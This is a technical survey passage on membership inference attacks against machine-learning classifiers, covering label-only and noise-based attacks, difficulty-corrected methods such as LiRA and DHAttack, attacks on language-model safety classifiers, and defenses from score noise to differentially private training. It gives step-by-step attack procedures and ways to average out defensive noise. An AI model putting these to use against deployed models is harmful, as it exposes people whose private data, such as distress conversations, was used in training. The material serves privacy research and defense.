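Random-noise queries are also less conspicuous in one respect. Wu and colleagues show that the target's highest confidence score is typically much lower on boundary-search queries than on ordinary inputs, because many of these queries lie close to the boundary. An owner who records the scores can notice this even if customers see only labels. With random noise, at the best noise level for a flat boundary, about 94% of noisy copies keep their label, and many are far from a tie between classes. The owner can still look for large numbers of nearly identical inputs, so an attacker who submits hundreds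 of copies in one batch loses much of this advantage.

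## Correcting distance for how hard an example is

A clear photograph of a truck may lie far from the decision boundary of any good classifier, including one trained without it, but a blurry photograph of a half-hidden cat may lie close to the boundary even of a classifier trained on it. A single threshold on distance then wrongly labels the truck a member and the cat a non-member. Attacks that use scores have the same problem. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that an easy non-member can have a lower loss than a hard member.

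Suppose the owner of the class-mean classifier retrains it many times, each time on 1,000 fresh examples, always leaving out one particular example at distance *D* from the ideal boundary. That example's distance from the trained boundaries averages 0.75*D*, with a standard deviation of 0.66 because the training sets differ. An easy example with *D* = 4 therefore lies about 3.0 from the boundary of a model that never trained on it. A hard example with *D* = 1 lies about 0.75 away, and including it in the training set adds 1.16, for a total of 1.91. Ranking by raw distance would therefore place the easy non-member well above the hard member.

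### Why strict thresholds suffer most

An attacker who tolerates one false alarm per thousand non-members can flag only the examples with the greatest distances, and these are mostly easy ones. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern for the loss on their CIFAR-10 model, which had 92% test accuracy. A threshold on the loss was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack flags first, only 48% were members. At false positive rates below 20%, the attack was no better than guessing.

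The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack was good at ruling examples out. This is useful in cases like the one Chen and colleagues consider, where a copyright owner wants to screen a large collection without missing any member and can tolerate false alarms. It does not help someone who wants to show that a particular person was in the data.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in models trained with and without it. Some images had a low loss even in models that had not trained on them. Training also lowered the loss much more for some images than for others, so no single threshold works for all images.

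Coarser corrections don't solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues tried a separate threshold for each class, which did not improve the attack at low false positive rates. *XposedMIA* lets the attacker choose, using examples whose membership is known, whether a large or a small distance should count as evidence of membership. The same choice applies to every example, so it cannot separate an easy non-member from a hard member.

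### Comparing an example with itself

An attacker can instead test whether the example lies further from the target's boundary than it would if the target had not trained on it. The attacker can estimate the distance without training on the example by using shadow models trained without it.

Carlini and colleagues apply this idea to confidence scores in their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the candidate in the training data and half without. For each model, the attacker converts the confidence *p* in the candidate's true class to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, then fits one Gaussian to the values from each half. The membership score is the ratio of the two Gaussian densities at the target model's value. In logistic regression, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is proportional to the boundary distance, so LiRA already corrects distance for how hard the example is in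 that case.

Training new models for every candidate takes a lot of compute. An "offline" version needs less because it uses only models trained without the candidate. It measures how unusual the target's value would be for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full version with the same number of shadow models.

On CIFAR-10, the full version found 8.4% of members at that rate, and a plain loss threshold found none. Their balanced accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.4%. An older method that sets a threshold for each example had a balanced accuracy of only 56.3% but still found 1.7% of members at the same low rate, so balanced accuracy can completely hide the benefit of adjusting for difficulty. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) likewise describes global thresholds as worse than thresholds adjusted for difficulty,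 particularly at low false positive rates.

For the class-mean classifier, one can calculate the gain exactly. Among members, and likewise among non-members, the distances have a standard deviation of 1. This combines a standard deviation of 0.75 from difficulty and 0.66 from the randomness of the training set (their squares add up to 1). Comparing the same example's distance in models trained with and without it removes the variation due to difficulty. Membership then shifts the distance by 1.16/0.66 ≈ 1.75 standard deviations instead of 1.16.

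| Class-mean classifier, 1,000 training examples | Raw distance | Corrected, many shadow models | Corrected, one shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift due to membership, in standard deviations | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Members found at 0.1% false positives | 2.6% | 9% | 3.2% |

With only one shadow model, the attacker subtracts a single distance that is itself random, and most of the gain disappears. Jebreel and colleagues cite similar evidence that LiRA fell to near-random guessing with two shadow models.

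### How DHAttack works

DHAttack, the method in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, brings this correction to attackers who see only labels. It measures distance along one fixed line instead of looking for the nearest boundary point. The distance along an arbitrary line says little by itself, but the attacker only has to compare it with the distance along the same line in other models. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the steps were:

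1. Submit 20,000 reference images, which do not include the candidate, to the target and record its labels.
2. Train 256 shadow models on these images and labels.
3. Draw a straight line from the candidate to a completely white image and divide it into 30 equal steps.
4. On each shadow model, move along the line until the label differs from the candidate's true label. Record the number of steps, or 30 if the label never changes.
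5. Fit a Gaussian to the 256 numbers. It describes where the boundary would lie if the candidate were a non-member.
6. Count the steps on the target in the same way, which takes about 30 queries at most.
7. The score is the probability that a random draw from the Gaussian falls below the target's count. Flag the candidate if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an easy non-member is 24 steps from the boundary on average across the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 2, and 25 steps from it on the target. Its score is Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69. A hard member averages 8 steps on the shadow models, with the same standard deviation, and is at 13 on the target. Its score is Φ(2.5) ≈ 0.994. The member now ranks higher, although it is much closer to the boundary.

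If the Gaussian described non-members perfectly, a threshold of 0.999 would wrongly flag 0.1% of them, whether easy or hard. That threshold would still miss the hard member, which would have to be about 14.2 steps from the decision boundary to be flagged.

The white image works because it is unlike any photograph in the data, so nearly every candidate changes label on the way to it. Lines that ended at another CIFAR-10 image worked less well, since a candidate may keep its label all the way to a similar image. The attacker could find the crossing with fewer queries by repeatedly halving the line, but the label sometimes changes back and forth along it, so the paper avoids this method.

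Measuring along one line also avoids the errors of short searches. With 500 queries, a short search placed one non-member further from the decision boundary than one member. On the same two images, ten queries along the line gave normalized distances of 0.70 for the member and 0.20 for the non-member, and the member's distance was still larger with 20, 30 and 50 queries.

### Results against noise and searches

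The next table compares the attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on 10,000 images and tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The noise baseline is the fixed-noise attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, which the paper calls NRA. The paper reports each attack at its best number of queries, which is 100 to 1,000 for noise, 700 to 21,000 for searches and 30 to 50 for DHAttack.

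| | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training / test accuracy | 100% / 75.6% | 98.7% / 66.2% | 98.6% / 66.7% |
| Members found at 0.1% false positives: noise | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| Same, better of two boundary searches | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| Same, DHAttack | 1.56% | 2.58% | 2.93% |
| AUC: noise | 0.700 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| AUC: DHAttack | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.750 |

Guessing finds 0.1% of members at this false positive rate, so the noise attack was barely better than guessing. On VGG-16, the noise attack flagged about 17 members and 10 non-members, while DHAttack flagged about 156 members and the same number of non-members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, 63% of the examples DHAttack flagged would be members, compared with 16% for the noise attack. YOQO, which uses one query, found only 0.17% to 0.18% of members on these networks.

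The noise baseline is probably weaker than it should be. Based on the accuracies in the table, the gap attack alone has an AUC of about 0.66 on ResNet-56 and MobileNetV2, which is higher than the noise attack's. An attack that gives misclassified examples the lowest score should do at least as well as the gap attack. This shortfall affects the bottom of the ranking more than the top, so it explains little of the difference at 0.1% false positives. A noise level chosen for average accuracy might explain more of that difference, because strict thresholds need stronger noise.

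The percentages for DHAttack are also unstable because the false positive rate depends on just ten images. For MobileNetV2, the paper reports 2.93% in one comparison and 4.00% in another with datasets of the same size. Such variation could explain a 1.5-fold difference between versions of DHAttack, but not a ten- to twentyfold advantage over noise.

### When the attacker knows less

DHAttack assumes that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training set and knows the target's architecture and training settings. The paper relaxes each assumption separately:

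- **Different data.** With reference images from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, DHAttack found 0.86% of VGG-16's members at 0.1% false positives, down from 1.56%. The best competing attack found 0.34% with data from the right distribution.
- **Different architecture.** With VGG-16 shadow models, it found 1.23% of MobileNetV2's members.
- **No relabeling.** When the attacker skipped step 1 and used the images' original labels, the result for VGG-16 fell from 1.56% to 1.38%.
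- **One shadow model.** When the attacker simply subtracted one shadow model's distance from the target's, it fell to 0.32%, as the class-mean calculation would suggest.

Relabeling could even work against the attacker, because Li and Zhang's shadow models inherited part of the target's membership signal through the target's labels. A shadow model that copies the target too closely is no longer a good approximation of a model trained without the candidate. The measured effect of relabeling is small enough to be due to chance.

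The attack is much weaker outside heavily overfitted image models. As the number of training images for MobileNetV2 rose from 10,000 to 30,000, the share of members found at 0.1% false positives fell from 4.00% to 0.96%. On two traffic-sign models with accuracy gaps of 7 and 8 points, the share was 0.16% and 0.68%, but those tests had only 1,500 non-members, so the threshold depends on one or two images. On the Purchase records, DHAttack found 0.34% of members and the noise method found 0.21%. The paper attributes DHAttack's weak result there to the lack of a good equivalent of the white image for binary records.

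### Examples near an independent model's boundary

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (May 2026) examines classifiers that label conversations with chatbots as safe or unsafe, or flag signs of distress in users. It finds that the examples near the boundary are the most exposed, which appears to contradict the rule that members lie far from the boundary.

The researchers fine-tuned language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters as two-class classifiers. The attacker trains a separate classifier on other data and keeps only the candidates whose true labels get the lowest confidence from that classifier. The attacker then runs a simple form of LiRA on those candidates, subtracting the log confidence of one reference model from that of the target. Because this attack uses the target's confidence scores, the results do not carry over directly to label-only access.

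Exposure rose steadily as the independent classifier's confidence fell. On all four language models, the attack worked best on the tenth of candidates with the lowest confidence and was closer to guessing on the tenth with the highest. In a test on posts from a depression forum, restricting the attack to the hardest candidates raised the AUC to 0.87, from between 0.61 and 0.65. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack found 37.5% of the selected members, compared with 14% to 17% of all members without selection.

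The selected groups contained only 20 examples per label, so a 5% false positive rate amounts to one or two non-members. The 37.5% is also a share of a small, hand-picked group, so it does not mean that the attacker identifies more people overall.

The abstract's main result is that an attacker can recover 19% of the conversations flagged for distress at a 5% false positive rate, 3.5 times as many as with the best standard attacks. This is harder to assess because the paper also reports 18.9% for one model on this kind of data without boundary selection. The depression test is better evidence for the effect of selecting hard examples.

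### What training changes

The two findings are compatible because they refer to distances in different models. The safety-classifier study selects examples that lie near the boundary of a model trained without them. DHAttack flags examples that lie further from the target's boundary than from the boundaries of models trained without them. In both cases, the evidence of membership is how much training on an example changes its distance from the boundary.

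Gradient descent makes this change larger for hard examples because it gives more weight to examples the model classifies with low confidence. In logistic regression, an example with a confidence of 0.52 gets 48 times as much weight as one with a confidence of 0.99. An easy example is already far from the boundary, so training on it changes little and leaves the attacker almost nothing to detect. The class-mean classifier lacks this effect because averaging gives every example equal weight.

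Duplicates fit the same explanation, since each copy of an example adds its own push. In the safety-classifier study, including training documents two or four times raised the AUC on the selected examples by 0.11 and 0.14 respectively. Using paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered it by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with no duplication, while the classifier became more accurate.

A hard example's membership can still be difficult for an attacker to infer. If the model never learns to fit the example, it stays near the boundary whether or not the model trained on it. The most exposed examples are those that models get wrong or barely right without training on them, but fit well once they do.

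### Correcting the noise estimate

The same correction should work with distances estimated from random noise. The attacker submits *N* noisy copies of the candidate to the target, as before, and also runs noisy copies through each shadow model. The attacker then converts the flip rates into distances, fits a Gaussian to the shadow models' distances and checks where the target's distance falls in that distribution.

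This correction adds no queries to the target. With 256 shadow models and 100 copies, it takes 25,600 extra predictions per candidate, all run on the attacker's own computer. Training the shadow models takes more computation, but the attacker does it once for all candidates.

Shadow models also help with two problems in estimating distance from noise. The best noise level σ differs between examples, and the attacker can use the shadow models to find a σ that produces a useful number of flips for each candidate. The errors from curved boundaries, several neighboring classes and clipped pixels also differ between examples. These errors largely cancel when the attacker compares the target model with the shadow models, to the extent that the boundary has a similar shape around the same example in every model.

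The remaining error is the random error in counting flips. In the class-mean classifier, if the attacker makes 100 copies of a candidate of average difficulty (*D* = 2) at σ = 2.4 and flags it when at most four copies flip, the false positive rate is about 0.1% and the detection rate is roughly 5%. That is about half the detection rate that exact distances would give after correction, but three times the 1.6% rate of the uncorrected noise attack with the same number of queries.

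With 30 queries, DHAttack locates the crossing along its line to within one step, or about 7% of a distance of 15 steps, while 30 noisy copies at the best noise level leave an error of about 23%. But noise needs no white image, and random flips keep binary records valid, so a corrected noise attack might do better than DHAttack on records such as Purchase.

The available experiments test this only indirectly. When DHAttack used gradual blurring instead of the line to the white image, it found 0.90% to 3.30% of members at 0.1% false positives on the three CIFAR-10 networks. Rotation gave 0.18% to 1.22%, and resizing at most 0.30%. The correction therefore works with more than one way of measuring distance, but it cannot make up for a poor one. Random noise was not among the alternatives tested. Carlini and colleagues tested an earlier attack that submits 100 copies of an example with Gaussian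 noise added and measures how the loss changes. It failed at low false positive rates even with a carefully chosen noise level, but it did not correct for difficulty.

### Attacks on well-trained models

The networks in the DHAttack experiments had accuracy gaps of 24 to 33 points, so the results may be weak evidence about models an owner would deploy. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested LiRA with 256 shadow models on better-trained classifiers. LiRA's offline version is closest to DHAttack because both compare the target only with models trained without the candidate.

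| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Full LiRA, members found at 0.1% false positives | Offline LiRA, same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Same, fine-tuned from a pre-trained network | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The measures against overfitting, which included more varied image alterations during training and stronger limits on the weights, made the classifier slightly more accurate and the attack much weaker. On the fine-tuned network, the offline attack was no better than guessing. Since LiRA uses confidence scores, an attacker who sees only labels would probably not do better on these models.

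The usual way of reporting results also makes attacks look stronger than they are. Researchers typically pick the threshold that gives 0.1% false positives on the target, which requires knowing which examples are members. Chen and colleagues call this "audit mode". In "attack mode", the attacker must set the threshold on other data. Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds on shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, and assumed that one candidate in ten was a member. On the CIFAR-10 model with standard training, about 97% of the examples the offline attack flagged were members. The figure was 73% on average with stronger measures against overfitting, though it varied widely between target models, and 37% with fine-tuning.

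Which examples the attack flags also depends on chance. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the full attack twelve times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different random seeds. Any two runs shared about half of the flagged examples, but only 367 of the 4,833 examples flagged in at least one run were flagged in all twelve. The ranking of examples by exposure was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Difficulty therefore helps predict who is at risk, but whether the attack identifies a particular person also depends on the training run.

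These results weaken the case that corrected attacks threaten every classifier, but they do not rule out a threat to models with small training sets, models trained from scratch with little regularization, or fine-tuned models in general. LiRA reached an AUC of up to 0.87 on some of the safety classifiers, which were also fine-tuned, without selecting hard examples.

### Non-members disguised as members

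The example may come from someone other than the attacker, such as a person who wants to show that a company trained on their photographs. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a person can make a non-member look like a member with changes too small to see.

Their method uses the target's gradients to alter an image step by step, raising the model's confidence in the true class. It changes each color value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. In a CIFAR-10 test with equal numbers of true members and altered non-members, the altered images scored higher than true members about 95% of the time, compared with about 61% on CIFAR-100.

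The changes can be large compared with the distances that label-only attacks measure. Changing all 3,072 features of a CIFAR image by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.87, while searches have found typical boundary distances of 0.1 to 0.2. A change that raises confidence usually also moves the image away from the boundary, so raw distance is probably just as easy to manipulate.

Gao and colleagues found that their altered images also fooled LiRA and other attacks that correct for difficulty. An altered image may also lie further from the shadow models' boundaries, which the correction would account for. But the alteration fits the target's particular boundary, and the shadow models do not share all of its details.

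Gao and colleagues can detect many altered images because the model's loss changes unusually little when those images are changed slightly further. The test needs the model's gradients, or at least its scores, so someone who sees only the model's labels cannot use it directly. The method for creating the images also assumes full access to the model. The manipulation therefore matters most when membership serves as evidence in a dispute, and an attacker who already holds a genuine record of the victim has little reason to worry about it.

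## Noise added by the model's owner

Noise that an attacker adds to queries doesn't change the model. Its variance only affects how precisely the attacker can measure existing distances to the decision boundary. The model's owner can also add noise to the answers the model returns, to the queries before the model processes them, or to the training process. An attacker can usually average away noise in the answers by submitting more queries. Noise added during training stays in the model, so more queries don't remove it, but adding enough for a meaningful privacy guarantee often makes the model much less accurate.

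### Why hiding the scores fails

An owner who returns confidence scores may try to disguise them with noise. MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, adds a noise vector to the scores for each query. The owner trains a membership classifier and searches for noise that fools it. The altered scores must still add up to 1, and the class with the highest score must stay the same.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a strong version of MemGuard that could change the scores in any way that kept the top class. On Texas-100, Purchase-100, Location and Adult, the accuracy of the attack that used all the scores fell from as much as 92.6% to 50.0%. The noise attack was as accurate as before on all four datasets, because it uses only labels and MemGuard never changes a label.

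The 50.0% figure overstates the protection even against attackers who see scores. They can take the top class from the scores and run the gap attack, which was 73.9% accurate on Texas-100. The score-based attack did worse only because the attacker had tuned it on shadow models without MemGuard. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore recommend the gap attack as a check on any defense. If a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defense has hidden the signal without removing it.

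They found a similar problem with adversarial regularization, which trains the classifier to fool a membership attack that the owner trains alongside it. The score-based attack's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of random guessing, but label-only attacks were much more accurate because the defense barely reduced the gap between training and test accuracy. Label-only attacks were at most 3 points more accurate than the gap attack, but the classifier's test accuracy was only 20% to 45%.

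HAMP, a defense from 2024, trains the classifier on softened labels that discourage confident predictions. It also replaces each query's scores with low ones taken from a random input, while keeping the classes in the same order. In *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2026), Forough and Haddadi tested HAMP against six score-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, all six fell to 50.0%, while test accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.2%. They did not test a label-only attack. Replacing the scores cannot affect such an attack because the top class stays the same, so any protection would have to come from the softened labels.

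### Replacing labels at random

An owner who returns only labels can randomize the labels. Rahimian and colleagues adapted randomized response, a survey technique from 1965 in which people give partly random answers to sensitive yes-or-no questions. The owner returns the model's label with probability 3/4, and otherwise returns another class chosen at random.

Suppose the model gives the correct label to a share *s* of an example's noisy copies. Let ρ be the probability that the owner replaces a label and *C* the number of classes. The attacker sees a correct label if the model was right and the owner kept the label, or if the model was wrong and the replacement happened to be the correct class. The share of correct labels that the attacker sees is therefore

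$$s'=(1-\rho)\,s+\frac{\rho}{C-1}(1-s)=\frac{\rho}{C-1}+\left(1-\frac{\rho\,C}{C-1}\right)s.$$

The equation is linear in *s*, so the replacement shrinks every difference between examples by the same factor. For ρ = 1/4, the factor is 0.72 with ten classes and 0.75 with a hundred. The order of the examples does not change, and an attacker who knows ρ can solve the equation for *s*.

The defense makes the counts noisier relative to the differences between them. The two earlier examples are at distances of 0.5 and 1.0 from a flat boundary, with attacker noise of σ = 0.5 and ten classes. Their expected scores are 0.84 and 0.98 without the defense, and 0.64 and 0.73 with it. For 100 copies of each example, the defense reduces the difference between the scores from 3.4 standard deviations to 1.5, so the attacker needs about five times as many copies to separate the two examples as well as before.

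Rahimian and colleagues attacked this defense with 100 copies per example. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100, from 0.67 to 0.57 on Purchase-100 and from 0.89 to 0.80 on Location. They did not test the attack with more queries, although the formula implies that this would recover most of the lost AUC. Ordinary users permanently lose accuracy, because about a quarter of correct answers become wrong. By the formula, a Purchase-100 classifier with 78% test accuracy would drop to about 59%.

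The owner can store each answer and return it whenever the same input comes back, which stops an attacker from averaging over repeated submissions of that input. Storing answers does little against the noise attack, because every noisy copy is a different input and gets its own random draw. The attacker can even recover the model's label for the unaltered example by submitting copies with noise too weak to change the prediction. With 21 such copies, the majority answer is the model's own label more than 99% of the time.

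### Adding noise to the scores

The owner can also add noise to the scores before choosing the top class. For a linear classifier with two classes, suppose the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to the score $w\cdot x+b$ and returns the resulting label. An example at distance *d* has a score of magnitude $d\,\|w\|$, so the label flips with probability $\Phi(-d\,\|w\|/\nu)$. This is exactly the flip rate that an attacker would get by adding noise with standard deviation $\nu/\|w\|$ to the input. If the attacker adds noise as well, the variances add up:

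$$r=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\nu^2/\|w\|^2}}\right).$$

If the owner adds fresh noise to the scores for each query, the attacker can submit the unaltered example many times and estimate its distance to the decision boundary from how often the label changes.

In the class-mean classifier with 1,000 training examples, a total noise level of 1.8 gives the best attack with a single copy. If the owner's noise is equivalent to an input noise level of 1, the attacker reaches the same total by adding noise at 1.5 instead of 1.8. If the owner's noise is equivalent to a level of 10, far above the best total, the classifier labels only 56% of fresh examples correctly. An attacker with 10,000 queries per example would still reach 72% accuracy, the same as with exact distances.

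DynaNoise, the defense that Forough and Haddadi propose, sets the variance separately for each query. It calculates the entropy *H* of the scores, which is zero when all the confidence is on one class and reaches its maximum, log *k*, when the confidence is spread evenly over all *k* classes. The variance of the noise on each class score is

$$\sigma(q)^2=\sigma_0^2\left[1+\lambda\left(1-\frac{H}{\log k}\right)\right].$$

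A completely confident prediction therefore gets noise with variance $\sigma_0^2(1+\lambda)$, and one spread evenly across the classes gets $\sigma_0^2$. The reasoning is that confident predictions reveal more about membership. DynaNoise then divides the noisy scores by a constant greater than 1, called the temperature, which makes the final confidences less extreme.

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell slightly, from 78.8% to 78.1%. The accuracy of LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, fell from 61.0% to 53.4%, and that of a simple confidence-threshold attack fell from 61.2% to 50.1%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, LiRA's accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 56.0%.

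The LiRA attacker's shadow models did not use the defense, so these tests have the weakness that Choquette-Choo and colleagues found in the MemGuard evaluation. The confidence attack used a fixed threshold of 0.9, which a higher temperature can defeat by lowering all the confidences. Varying the base variance $\sigma_0^2$ or λ changed the attacks' success only slightly, while raising the temperature reduced it more. Much of the measured protection therefore seems to come from rescaling the scores, which an attacker could copy in the shadow models.

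Forough and Haddadi state that DynaNoise does not defend against label-only attacks, and that an attacker could average out the noise with repeated queries. The temperature does not affect the label. With two classes, the variable variance also does not reverse the order of examples by how often their labels flip. A more confident prediction gets more noise, but the noise grows more slowly than the difference between the two scores, so its label still flips less often.

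*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* proposes a simpler version for classifiers that flag unsafe or distressed conversations. The owner adds Laplace noise to both class scores. Noise scales up to 0.1 lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. A scale of 0.5 lowered the AUC on the smallest of the four language models from 0.87 to 0.70.

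The attacker in that experiment saw the class probabilities, so the experiment did not test the defense against label-only attacks. Noise at a scale of 0.1 would rarely change a label, since by calculation even an input with 60% confidence would keep its label about 97% of the time. The defense works at this scale by blurring small differences in confidence, which a label-only attacker never sees. Stronger noise would flip labels mostly near the boundary, which is where this paper's attacker looks for exposed examples. Repeated queries could then reveal how close each example is to the boundary.

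### Adding noise to each query

Rajabi and colleagues designed LDL to defend models that the owner cannot retrain. For each query, the owner makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each, runs the model on all of them, averages the outputs and returns the top class. Rajabi and colleagues describe the result as a sphere around each query within which the label stays the same. An attacker would need a larger change to the query to reach a different label, and the defense aims to make the size of this change similar for members and non-members.

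This is close to the noise-averaged classifier of Cohen and colleagues. Its guaranteed radius depends on σ, which the owner chooses, and on the share of noisy copies that get the most common label. That share is usually higher for members, so their guaranteed regions are usually larger. The guarantee does not make members and non-members more alike.

With two classes and a flat boundary, LDL has no effect because the averaged classifier is the same as the original, so any protection must come from curved boundaries. An overfitted network may return a member's label only in a small pocket around it. If the owner's noise moves most noisy copies of the member outside the pocket, the averaged classifier returns the label of the surrounding region, and the member loses its advantage over non-members.

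Rajabi and colleagues tested LDL against label-only attacks, including one that submits 1,000 noisy copies of each example at each noise level. On four image datasets, LDL reduced the success of a HopSkipJump attacker who knew the true labels to about that of the gap attack. An attacker without the true labels did no better than guessing. The random-noise attack was weaker than HopSkipJump on undefended models, but the owner had to add noise with a larger variance to suppress it.

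The paper gives the range from 0.02 to 0.06 as a variance in most places and as a standard deviation in one. If it is a variance, the standard deviations are about 0.14 to 0.24, similar to or larger than the 0.13 that worked best in Rahimian and colleagues' noise attack on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell as the variance rose, most sharply on the traffic signs and faces. Classifiers meant for this kind of averaging usually train on noisy inputs so that they can still recognize them, but LDL is for models that are already trained.

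Rajabi and colleagues also model the effect of the noise variance by multiplying the attacker's advantage by a factor that falls as the variance rises. They fit two versions of this factor to their measurements. One version, $e^{-4.88\sigma^2}$, removes about 9% of the advantage at a variance of 0.02 and 25% at 0.06. The other removes about 35% and 50% at the same variances. Both curves match the experiments only roughly, so neither reliably predicts how much noise an owner needs.

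For binary records, LDL flips each feature with probability *p* instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the results are much worse for the owner. The last column below gives the result of the gap attack formula for the member and non-member accuracies that Rajabi and colleagues report.

| Dataset and flip probability | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Reported attack accuracy | Gap attack, calculated |
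|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, no defense | 100% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% |
| Purchase, 0.0166 | 59% | 13.5% | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Location, no defense | 100% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Location, 0.0022 | 100% | 30% | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| Location, 0.011 | 98.5% | 15.5% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Texas, no defense | 100% | 54.5% | 83.5% | 72.8% |
| Texas, 0.00032 | 36% | 17% | 62.0% | 59.5% |

On Location, the stronger noise appears to lower the attack's accuracy from 92.5% to 80.3%, but it makes the gap attack, which submits each record only once, far stronger. The defended model still labels almost every member correctly and gets most other records wrong, so the gap attack would be 91.5% accurate. On Texas, the noise weakened both attacks, but the model was then right about only 17% of fresh records.

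### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of a computation's outcomes. Suppose an owner uses a randomized algorithm to train one model with a person's record and another without it. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes, the probability with the record is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability without it, plus a small δ. The same must hold with the two cases reversed.

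The definition also covers anything an attacker computes from the model, so it limits every membership attack. The attack's true positive rate can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of members, plus δ. With ε = 8, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 3,000, so at the same false positive rate the bound allows an attack to find every member. More queries do not raise the limit, because the randomness is already in the trained model.

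Randomized response also satisfies differential privacy for a single answer. Rahimian and colleagues calculate ε = ln(3*C* − 3) for *C* classes, which is about 5.7 for 100 classes. But under the simplest accounting, ε adds up over independent answers, so answering queries on 100 noisy copies of an input brings the total to about 570, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

The standard method for training a private model is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes each training step in two ways:

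1. Calculate each example's gradient, the push it would give to the weights, and shorten it if it is longer than a fixed length *c*.
2. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation *m* times *c* to every weight's total, then take the step as usual.

The number *m* is the noise multiplier. Shortening the gradients limits how far any one example can move the boundary, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a given example moved it. Hard examples usually move the boundary the most, so they lose the most influence.

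For the class-mean classifier, we can calculate how this changes boundary distance. The owner trains it in a single step, by averaging the examples. To make it private, the owner limits each example to the typical length of about 55, averages them, and adds noise with standard deviation 55*m*/*n* to each weight, where *n* is the number of training examples. The noise does not change a member's average overlap with itself, which was the source of its extra distance. But it lengthens the weight vector, and since distances are divided by that length, they all shrink.

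| Training examples | Noise multiplier | Mean distance, members | Mean distance, non-members | Test accuracy | Accuracy of best distance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.66 | 1.50 | 93% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.74 | 0.98 | 84% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.08 | 1.93 | 97% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 95% | 52% |

The multipliers of 3.8 and 4.3 give ε of about 1 when δ is one over the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, this guarantee lowers test accuracy by 30 points. With 10,000, it lowers accuracy by about 2 points, because each example contributes less to the average and the owner can hide it with less noise. Models trained on little data, which leak the most, therefore also lose the most accuracy.

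### Private training in practice

Rahimian and colleagues trained their five target models with DP-SGD at several noise levels. For each dataset, they chose the strongest noise at which the model kept at least 80% of its original accuracy, then ran the label-only attack with 100 copies.

| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Approximate ε | AUC without defense | AUC with private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
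| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 50,000,000 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Purchase-100 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Texas-100 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Location | 0.5 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The attack did about as well as guessing on four of the five datasets, although values of ε this large guarantee practically nothing. Rahimian and colleagues suggest that the attacks use very little of the information in the model, whereas ε has to bound what any possible attacker could learn. They tested only their own attack in this setting, so a stronger one might still succeed.

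The protection may also have come from something other than the noise. In the class-mean classifier, a noise multiplier of 0.01 changes the distances by less than a tenth of a percent. Shortening the gradients and the lower accuracy that Rahimian and colleagues allowed could reduce overfitting without any noise. Their noise levels start at 0.0005, and they did not test shortened gradients without noise, so their experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of the noise.

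Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried private training on CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 training images. They used a noise multiplier of 0.5 and varied the number of training steps to get ε between 10 and 250. Matching the test accuracy of undefended models required ε above 100, which they considered a mostly meaningless privacy guarantee. Most other measures against overfitting left even the gap attack at 60% accuracy or more. Only private training and a very strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leak, but both made the models underfit.

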